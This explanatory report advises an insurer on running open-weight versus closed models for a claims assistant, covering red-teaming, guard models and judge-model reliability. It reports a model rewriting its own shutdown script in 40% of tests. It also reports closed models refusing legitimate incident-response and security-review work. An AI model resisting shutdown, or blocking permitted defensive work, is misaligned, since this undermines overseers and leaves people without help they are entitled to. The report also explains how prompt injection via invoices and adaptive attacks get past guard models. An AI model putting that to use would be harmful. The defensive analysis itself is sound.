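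Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (late November 2026) tested the August version of the model with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change or veto the findings. Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

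The guardrails also changed how the model behaved as an agent. In tests where it could rewrite the script that would shut it down, it did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The overall pattern is more reliable and is encouraging for self-hosting, because operators can add a good part, though not all, of what the bare model lacks.

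How much weak resistance to jailbreaks matters depends on who can use the model. It is a serious fault in a public chatbot, but the insurer's handlers are unlikely to ask for help with a bioweapon, and if one did, there are easier ways to get a model without safeguards. The figures on hijacking are more relevant to a claims assistant, because every claimant can submit text that it reads.

### A public copy to practise on

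An attacker who knows which open-weight model the insurer uses can run the same one at home. Say that one hostile invoice in a thousand would get past it. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 3,000 variants works is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

Submitting 3,000 false claims would attract attention, so the attacker first tries 3,000 invoices on a private copy of the model. This takes some computing time, but nobody sees it. The attacker then submits only the invoice that worked. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text bring the model closer to the desired answer, which is much faster than guessing.

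Closed models reduce this risk but don't remove it. Attackers can buy access to the same API and practise there, though they pay for each attempt and the provider may notice them. They can also develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, though how well this works varies a lot. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere computed jailbreaks using small open models. These jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time, but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time.

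The same uncertainty gives the self-hosting insurer some protection. The attacker's copy lacks the insurer's instructions, fine-tuning and filters, so an invoice that works on that copy may fail on the insurer's system. But former employees and software suppliers know these details, so the insurer should plan as if the attacker knows its whole setup. Cryptographers have long designed systems in a similar way, assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key.

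Defenders can also study a public copy, and they probably outnumber attackers. The insurer, for example, can learn from CAISI's report about weaknesses in GLM-5.2 that it would not have found itself.

But flaws that outsiders find are harder to fix in a model than in open source software. When someone reports a bug in a program, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and users can install the update. Nobody can point to the lines in a weights file that make a model follow malicious instructions in an invoice. The developer usually has to train the model further, which produces a new model that the insurer has to test again. The new model may still have the flaw, as the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. On balance, outside scrutiny helps a deployer that follows the findings and can act on them, but it does more harm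 than good to one that downloads a model and forgets about it.

Criminals can also use open models as tools. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi model matched Anthropic's on three networks with stronger protection. The insurer faces this threat whichever model it runs, because attackers choose their own tools. The threat is relevant to whether developers should publish such weights, but it has little bearing on whether an insurer should use them once they are public.

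### What the deployer has to rebuild

Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without dealing with the risks. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the deployer becomes responsible for access controls, logging, monitoring, red-teaming and enforcing its own policies. A closed provider does some of this, but less than buyers may assume.

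| Safeguard | Closed model on the developer's API | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the model file | The developer | The insurer |
| Screening requests for dangerous content | Mostly the developer | The insurer |
| Screening documents for hidden instructions | Shared | The insurer |
| Checking that letters are correct | The insurer | The insurer |
| Limiting what the model can do | The insurer | The insurer |
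| Watching for misuse | The developer sees patterns across customers, and the insurer sees its own claims | The insurer sees only its own claims |

Checking the file is the easiest of these. Some older formats for weights can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, and in early 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that misused this feature. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, so the insurer should accept only that format. It should also check who published the file. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. Comparing the file's hash with that of the original developer's file would have exposed the edit.

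To screen text, the insurer can run its own open guard model, which is a safety classifier. Meta's Llama Guard sorts requests and answers into hazard categories such as violence or fraud. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies text using a policy that the deployer writes, so the insurer could have it flag any draft that gives medical advice. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Neither kind of guard model is designed mainly to detect a hostile line in an invoice, but there are separate detectors for that.

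In 2025, Meta tested a set of these, called LlamaFirewall, on a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings while reading text that contains attacks. Without protection, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. A small detector that screens incoming text reduced this to 7.5%, and adding a larger model that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked reduced it to 1.75%. But the guards sometimes stopped legitimate work, so the agents completed 42.7% of their proper tasks instead of 47.7%.

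The attacks in that test did not adapt to the guards. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences, including Meta's small detector, more than 90% of the time. Attackers can also download an open guard model and practise on it together with the main model. Guard models will stop careless attackers and copied attacks, which are probably most of what an insurer receives, but a determined fraudster could get through.

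Limiting what the model can do is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. The drafting assistant only needs to read one claim and its policy, so the insurer's software shouldn't let it open other customers' files, send email or approve payments. If malicious instructions in an invoice then take control of the model, the worst result is a bad draft on a handler's screen. Ordinary code can catch some bad drafts by comparing the sum in the letter with the calculated one and blocking any bank account number or web address that isn't in the insurer's records. These limits are just as necessary for a closed model and work equally well.

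A handler may still approve a plausible letter, so the insurer should also look for patterns over time. Suppose the assistant normally recommends full payment in 60% of burst-pipe claims, but does so in all 20 that include invoices from one plumber. If that plumber's claims were typical, the chance of this would be $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. The plumber may have careful customers, but someone should still read the 20 invoices to check for a hidden instruction, and run them again with the plumber's name changed to check for a trigger.

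## Closed frontier models as red-teamers, and why they may refuse

A tester at the insurer might write twenty hostile invoices in a day, while a fraudster with a private copy of the model can try thousands overnight. Provos would have a closed frontier model write the insurer's test attacks, which assumes that the strongest model finds the most flaws. Recent experiments mostly support that assumption, but writing attacks is among the tasks that closed models are most likely to refuse.

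### How automated red-teaming works

The tester gives an attacker model a goal, such as making the claims assistant offer full payment for a loss that clause 14 excludes. The attacker writes an invoice, and the assistant, which is the target, reads it and drafts a letter. A grader, often a judge model, then scores the letter. Here ordinary code could do it, because the tester already knows the correct payment is zero. The attacker reads the letter and the score, revises the invoice and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

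Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can revise them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model the same number of queries to a target under two conditions. It succeeded more often when it could learn from each attempt than when it made separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found a sharper contrast in attacks on Anthropic's models. Fixed disguises for harmful requests worked less than 0.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A method that explored many revisions and kept the promising ones worked 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Most successes needed only one or two revisions, so the insurer could learn a lot from even a short run.

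### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests, using four published methods and up to 25 attempts per request.

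Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, succeeded more often, and targets that scored higher were harder to break. The gap between the two scores predicted success well. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - 0.79$$

$s$ is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, and $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions. If the scores are equal, the bracket is zero and $s$ is 31%. The table applies the formula to invented scores for a strong open-weight attacker and a slightly stronger closed one.

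| Target | Open attacker scoring 87% | Closed attacker scoring 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Small model scoring 70% | 74% | 82% |
| Large open-weight model scoring 87% | 31% | 43% |
| Closed model scoring 90% | 21% | 31% |

The closed attacker does better in every row, as Provos would expect, but its lead is modest. An insurer that hosts a small model could find most of the model's weaknesses with a large open-weight attacker called through a hosting provider. Having the small model attack itself would be a mistake, since the formula then predicts 31% and the insurer would find fewer than half as many failures.

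These predictions go beyond the evidence, because the study used closed models only as targets. The attackers also tried to get harmful answers, which is different from hijacking an assistant through an invoice. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well a model resists attack.

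Results from 2026 fit the general pattern, though they don't repeat the whole experiment. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had frontier models pressure one another in five-turn conversations, and concludes that testing with a weak attacker understates how vulnerable a model is. Franco's attackers were fairly small open-weight Qwen models, but they sometimes broke much stronger Claude models. They succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, counting only the two methods Franco used against all three.

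Anthropic's newest model of the three appeared to be the least secure, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from the attacker. An insurer that runs the same red-team test every quarter would have this problem whenever a provider updated its closed attacker.

An attacker's special training may matter more than its general ability. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public competition in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, like the plumber's invoice. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by having it attack varied defending models that were learning at the same time, succeeded in far more scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their formula might not cover attackers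 trained this way. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as in some of its largest training runs of this kind, so an insurer could not build its own version. OpenAI's customers still benefit somewhat, because the company uses GPT-Red to make its models harder to hijack.

### Helping a weaker attacker

A scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its notes and divides a task into steps. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 49% on four benchmarks without one. With the best scaffold, the small model beat both GPT-5.4 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on all four benchmarks, though neither of those models had a scaffold. The model-written scaffolds did worse than a human-designed one where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps, and inventing a new attack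 may be such a task.

Stronger models seem to gain less from a complex harness, and *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that this is generally true in software engineering. Giving a closed attacker and an open one a good harness should therefore narrow the gap between them. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), cites earlier findings that structured harnesses help smaller models with attacks across several machines.

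None of these results is about red-teaming a language model, so they're only suggestive. Provos's own work supports the same conclusion, since GLM 5.1 could run the workflow that first ran on Claude, while a much smaller model could not. Scaffolding can probably make up for a lag of a few months, but it won't turn a tiny model into a good attacker. Provos's work also suggests using a closed model to write the harness and an open one to carry out the attacks. Writing the harness is closer to ordinary programming, although a safeguard might still block the request because of the harness's purpose.

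### What refusals do to the results

Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned all their attacker models to remove refusals before the experiment, which customers can't do to a closed model. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. The problem can therefore be severe, but GPT-4 is an old model and refusal rates may differ today.

Refusals also distort the measurement. Suppose the attacker refuses 85% of the time, and the insurer's assistant would fail against 20% of real attacks. If the insurer counts every refusal as an attack that the assistant resisted, it records a failure rate of $0.15 \times 20\% = 3\%$ instead of 20%. *AMT-X* (2026) warns that such results look the same as real robustness in the target.

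The logs therefore need to record which model refused, which is easy to get wrong. The first draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) confused models' refusals with providers' capacity errors in 400 penetration tests, and the researchers had to reclassify the runs. They recommend at least 30 runs for each pair of model and target. Even then, if an attack works about half the time, the measured rate could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low.

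Closed models differ widely in what they refuse. In those 400 tests, Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite refused nothing and fully exploited the target 85% of the time. In the persuasion study, Grok 4.20 always made the request it was supposed to. Claude models will do some milder probing, since the AuditBench agent that questioned models about hidden behaviours ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The insurer should try the exact job on several closed models before ruling them out.

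Many researchers avoid the problem by using an open-weight attacker modified not to refuse. *ADVERSA* trained one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in about ten hours on a single graphics processor, although it still refused occasionally. Franco used ready-made uncensored models. An insurer that keeps a model like this needs to restrict who can use it, because it will help an employee with almost anything.

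### Hugging Face's attack logs

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by OpenAI models under test, is the clearest case of closed models failing a defender. The attack ran from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal clusters over the weekend. The company's own AI tools for sorting security alerts helped it notice the attack.

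The attack log was full of failed attempts and decoys, and analysing it meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The closed models' guardrails blocked many of these requests because, according to Hugging Face, they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work", which left Hugging Face without a usable analysis.

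After switching to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Hugging Face could reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The Claude models never completed the same analysis, so the case isn't evidence that GLM-5.2 was better at it. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5.2. It was good enough for this analysis, and Hugging Face could use it immediately.

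Hugging Face is also better prepared than most companies to run a large model at short notice. An insurer without the hardware could try a hosted open-weight endpoint, but it would then be sending stolen passwords and malicious code to another company during an incident. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Refused security reviews

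Ordinary security reviews run into similar trouble. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng, co-founder of the online education company Coursera, describes a review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he and a colleague had released the week before. The team tried Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Codex made a decent map of possible attacks before it refused to go further. The team then completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, running in OpenWorker.

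Ng argues that refusing to look for flaws in a team's own code has no security benefit, since it is better for the team to find them before an attacker does. But the code was public, so a provider could not easily tell its maintainers from someone planning to attack its users. Ng also has an interest in promoting OpenWorker, and reports being more confident in its security but does not say how many flaws each model found.

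*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, November 2026) describes a product engineer asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he was building. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic's rules at the time allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so this was probably a false alarm caused by the company's deliberately wide safety margin. The engineer also complains that models sometimes refuse to help him check whether a publicly known attack would work on his systems.

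Trying to reproduce suspected flaws is an important part of defence. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without doing so. Some suspected flaws are unreachable in practice. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) is named for the burden that restrictive models place on security teams responding to an attack.

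These are mostly individual complaints, and people whose reviews went smoothly have less reason to write about them. The complaints therefore don't show how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. But the refusals affected experienced people doing defensive work, so an insurer shouldn't expect a good explanation in the prompt to be enough to prevent them.

### Vetted access

AI companies mainly address refusals by checking who the customer is and then relaxing the safeguards. OpenAI's programme started in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for work such as code review and malware analysis. For red-teaming and penetration testing, users could need further approval to use a specialised model,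 GPT-5.5-Cyber.

From April, Anthropic gave its strongest models to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, through Project Glasswing. Other defenders had the Cyber Verification Program, which in mid-July covered only Opus and Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the expanded version from October, which has three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

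| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, mid-July 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5-Cyber with further approval | Opus and Sonnet | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and newer models |
| Target time for a decision | None given | Two business days | Seven business days |
| Data retention | Approval does not include zero retention | Required | Required, with exceptions for some customers |

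Both companies therefore had programmes at the time of the break-in, but neither programme clearly solved Hugging Face's problem. Approval from Anthropic could have reduced the blocks on Opus, though not on Fable. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, Anthropic's target was to answer by Wednesday, the day before Hugging Face published its findings. Hugging Face would also have had to let Anthropic store the attack data. Its disclosure doesn't mention an application to either programme. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, after the break-in, that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme.

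The target response time has been longer since October, so a company that applies on the Monday of an incident might hear back on Wednesday of the following week. Vetted access is useful in an emergency only if the company already has it. The wait matters much less for a red-teaming exercise planned months ahead.

An insurer could plausibly qualify. OpenAI lists US Bank among its participants, so the programme isn't limited to security companies. Anthropic considers what an organisation does, how well it protects its own accounts, and whether Anthropic can verify it. Anthropic may turn down companies whose main business isn't defence, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Individuals can get only the Defense tier. Anthropic and the American government jointly review each organisation for Specialized Access, except existing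 Glasswing members.

Anthropic expects that some approved users will still be wrongly refused, and security researchers told InternetUA that the same request could get a full answer one day and none the next. Some teams also don't want to send their findings to a provider. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability research company Crowdfense, said his colleagues look for flaws on local systems and use closed models mainly for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates.

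Customers can also use a strong model without instructing it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that customers on Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to develop an attack. This answers part of Ng's complaint but helps the insurer much less, because scanning ordinary code won't find an invoice that fools the assistant.

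The programmes are mainly about attacks on computer systems, so the insurer should ask whether hostile invoices aimed at its own assistant qualify. Such invoices may not trigger a cyber safeguard at all, and the insurer would find out faster by doing a trial run than by applying.

### Account bans and safe harbours

A provider can't see that the insurer owns the assistant being attacked. It sees one account making thousands of attempts to manipulate an AI system, as a criminal practicing an attack would. If the insurer also uses that account for real claims, a suspension would stop production too. Provos's division prevents this because production runs on the insurer's own weights.

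Companies that use closed models for both production and testing should at least separate the accounts. OpenAI similarly requires customers with vetted access to reserve a workspace for internal security work and keep customer-facing products out of it. These customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. An insurer that self-hosts its assistant clearly owns the target, but one that uses a hosted endpoint may need the host's permission, because the attacks run on the host's servers.

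Researchers who test the AI companies' own models face a harder problem because the terms of service can prohibit the test. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from films. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith research. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also provide a technical safe harbour by protecting those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting independent bodies decide who qualifies or by offering a fair appeal.

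The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Independent vetting partly answers this, but it brings back the delays and exclusions of the access programmes. A safe harbour also protects only the person asking and doesn't oblige the model to answer. It would have helped Southen, but Hugging Face's log would still have gone unread. The insurer needs this protection less than a researcher does, because it is attacking its own system and only the attacker model's provider could object.

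### Choosing an attacker

For regular tests before each release, a pinned open-weight attacker is the better choice. It stays the same from one quarter to the next, so a rise in successful attacks must come from a change in the assistant or from chance. It also can't start refusing just before a release. The insurer should choose an attacker at least as capable as the model it is testing, give the attacker a good harness and replace it from time to time. At each replacement, the insurer should run the old and new attackers side by side once, so that it can tell whether a rise in successful attacks comes from a better attacker or a worse assistant.

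A closed frontier model is most useful for occasional searches for attacks that nobody at the insurer has thought of. These searches can wait for approval, and a refusal only delays them. The insurer can save every invoice that works as an attack and replay it before later releases without needing the closed model. Replaying old attacks won't find new ones, however, so it can't replace the live attacker.

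For work with real malware, stolen passwords or undisclosed flaws, the insurer should use an open-weight model run by its own staff or a trusted security firm. It should set this up before an incident and test it on an old attack log, because July's experience suggests that a closed model may stop halfway through the work. Vetted access is a good second option if the insurer is allowed to share the data.

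Using both kinds of attacker also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the closed model finds 30 weaknesses, the open one finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, so together they have found 35. The open model found 15 of the closed model's 30, which suggests, if the two searched independently, that it finds about half of all weaknesses. The total would then be about $20/0.5 = 40$, leaving about five to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. Two language models probably miss some of the same weaknesses, which would make the true total higher, so a human tester should still spend a few days looking for weaknesses that neither model would find.

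## Closed frontier models as judges of another model's output

Ordinary code can check the sum in a draft letter, but not whether the letter explains a rejection clearly or promises something the policy doesn't cover. With 500 drafts a night, the insurer needs a judge model for those checks, and Provos would use a closed frontier model.

### Rubrics, scores and human labels

The insurer writes a rubric, a list of what a good letter must do, such as giving the reason for any deduction. For each old claim, the insurer's software sends the judge the rubric, the claim file, the draft and usually a letter that a handler approved. The judge writes a short justification, then either a pass/fail verdict or a score from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two drafts of the same letter and picks the better one. This helps the insurer choose between two production models, but it doesn't show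 whether either is good enough.

Work can also score well on a rubric despite a serious fault. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. The best two met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The insurer should therefore decide which faults, such as stating the wrong excess, fail a letter outright, even if it is polite and clear.

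The insurer also has to check the judge. Handlers grade a sample of drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the insurer compares the two. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. If 91% of drafts are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the handlers 91% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of drafts on which the judge and the handlers agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them passes a draft. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

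*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbot answers, the best judges agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to this correction. That can't be the whole explanation, because with three possible labels and a one-in-three chance of agreeing at random, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% also excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, on which the judges presumably did badly.

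### Why a frontier model is the usual choice

The table shows some of the results from Norman and colleagues. JudgeBench contains questions with objectively correct answers. Position bias is how far a judge's choices depart from an even split between the first and second answer when each pair is shown in both orders.

| Judge | Weights | Kappa on expert preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa on correctness (JudgeBench) | Position bias |
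|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The choice of judge matters little for questions of taste but a lot where there is a right answer. A judge can't notice that a letter misapplies clause 14 without working out how the clause applies, which is about as hard as writing the letter. A slow, expensive judge is also easier to accept overnight, when no handler is waiting. The models Norman and colleagues tested are now at least eight months old, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in several, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which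 may have lowered those models' scores.

The most capable model isn't always the best judge. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), models judged translations from English into formal logic. Llama 3.3 70B agreed most with human labels (kappa 0.59), although it is one of the weakest judges in the JudgeBench table. The newest closed models agreed least because they were too strict, even with their own translations.

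A judge may be useless on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found almost no relation between a model's ranking of physics essays and the human ranking. The insurer can therefore use public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but it has to choose between the candidates using its own letters.

### When the judge changes and the product doesn't

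A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let $p$ be the true share of bad letters, TPR the share of bad letters that the judge fails, and FPR the share of good letters that it wrongly fails. The failure rate that the insurer sees is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Suppose handlers' labels show that TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.05, and the judge fails 12% of the drafts. Solving for $p$ gives

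$$p = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.85 - 0.05} = 8.75\%$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The paper also gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in TPR and FPR. If the judge grades 500 drafts and handlers label another 200 to measure its error rates, the margin is about 5.4 percentage points either way. The handlers' 200 labels alone would give a margin of about 3.9 points.

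The insurer would do better to skip the judge if it needs only one measurement. The judge becomes worthwhile when the insurer reuses the 200 labels for nightly measurements, but only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

Now suppose the provider updates the judge and its FPR rises to 0.08. The observed rate becomes $0.85 \times 0.0875 + 0.08 \times 0.9125 \approx 14.7\%$, although the letters are just as good as before. Correcting with the old error rates only lowers this to 12.2%, which makes bad letters seem almost 40% more common than before. The insurer might cancel a good release or spend a week looking for a nonexistent fault.

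A more lenient judge is more dangerous because it can hide a rise in failures. If TPR fell to 0.65 while the true failure rate rose to 11.7%, the judge would still fail 12% of the drafts, and the insurer would see no change.

Premise 5 of Provos's argument, that offline work tolerates changes in the model, is therefore wrong for a judge that tracks quality over time. The insurer can do without such a judge for a night, but an unnoticed change in the judge makes every later comparison with earlier scores unreliable. The premise holds better when the insurer compares two production models on the same night with the same judge. Even then, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for both models.

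Updating a judge model to a new version can substantially change its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of the same judge score a fixed set of research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions reached different pass/fail decisions on a third of the proposals.

Newer versions weren't always stricter, though. Among open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so no single correction could fix its scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a sensible, specific justification for each. It could still tell good code from bad.

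Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the whole scale has shifted but the items keep their order, the user can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the user has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score shouldn't be used. About 200 calls on a few dozen well-chosen items were enough to tell these cases apart, but Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing some of the data and have tested them on only two more pairs of models.

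### Order, length and favouritism

In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated a test, but it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time. Consistent verdicts therefore don't show that a judge is fair.

Verdicts on close comparisons are the most sensitive to the order of the two outputs. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), swapping the order reversed 7% of a three-judge panel's verdicts. It reversed 28% of the close ones and 2% of the clearest. The insurer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie.

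The length of an answer seems to affect a judge's verdict less than it used to. Studies from around 2023 found a large effect, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation for any of the 21 judges. They used only one set of instructions, so the insurer should still check whether its judge prefers long letters.

Judges may also favour their own writing. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports an experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones of similar quality. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts the bias at 68% to 88% across major commercial and open models. But not every model does this on every task. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias towards their own answers on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges.

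A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they really are better, which makes favouritism hard to separate from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with an independent standard of their quality. Even a judge that overrates itself by that standard may not be favouring its own style, since a model that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones will both produce worse answers and miss their flaws.

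Provos's division has an advantage here, because a closed judge didn't write the open model's letters. The insurer could lose this advantage by following Provos's other advice and training its open model on a closed model's saved answers. The trained model would write somewhat like its teacher, and a judge from the teacher's family might favour it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of this family preference among Qwen models that handle images and text. The insurer would be safer with a judge from a developer that had no part in the production model.

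### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges can cancel out individual mistakes, but only those that most of the judges don't share. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of letters and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about only $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong about 10%.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of agents that operate computers, judges from different families agreed almost as often as judges from the same family. The best judges struggled with the same hard cases.

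Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but the insurer still has a strong reason to have handlers read some letters that every judge passed.

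### Open-weight judges

The best open-weight judges are good enough to consider for this work. In the table, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly ahead of both. *OSReward* also placed the leading open-weight judges just behind the closed ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared open decision models with JEV, a commercial model that was right 88.3% of the time. Six of the open models matched JEV within sampling error.

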